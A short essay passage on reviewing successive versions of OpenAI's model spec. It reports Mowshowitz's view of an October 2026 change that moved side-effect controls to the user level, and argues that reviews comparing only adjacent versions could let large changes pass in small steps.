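Making every change explicit lets people see each step, but they still have to look at the steps together. Mowshowitz reviewed the changes in the October 2026 version and concluded that it was similar to the previous one in philosophy and practice. In one change, OpenAI moved the section on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regretted this but reported Claude Opus's assessment that it made no practical difference, given what users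 could already do.

That may well be right about this change. But reviews that compare each version only with the one before it could, over time, approve a large change made in small parts. OpenAI has published versions since 2024, so an outside reviewer could compare each new one with the first. Such a reviewer would have few established standards to work from. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers around the world now publish documents of this kind, but there is little independent guidance on how to write them.
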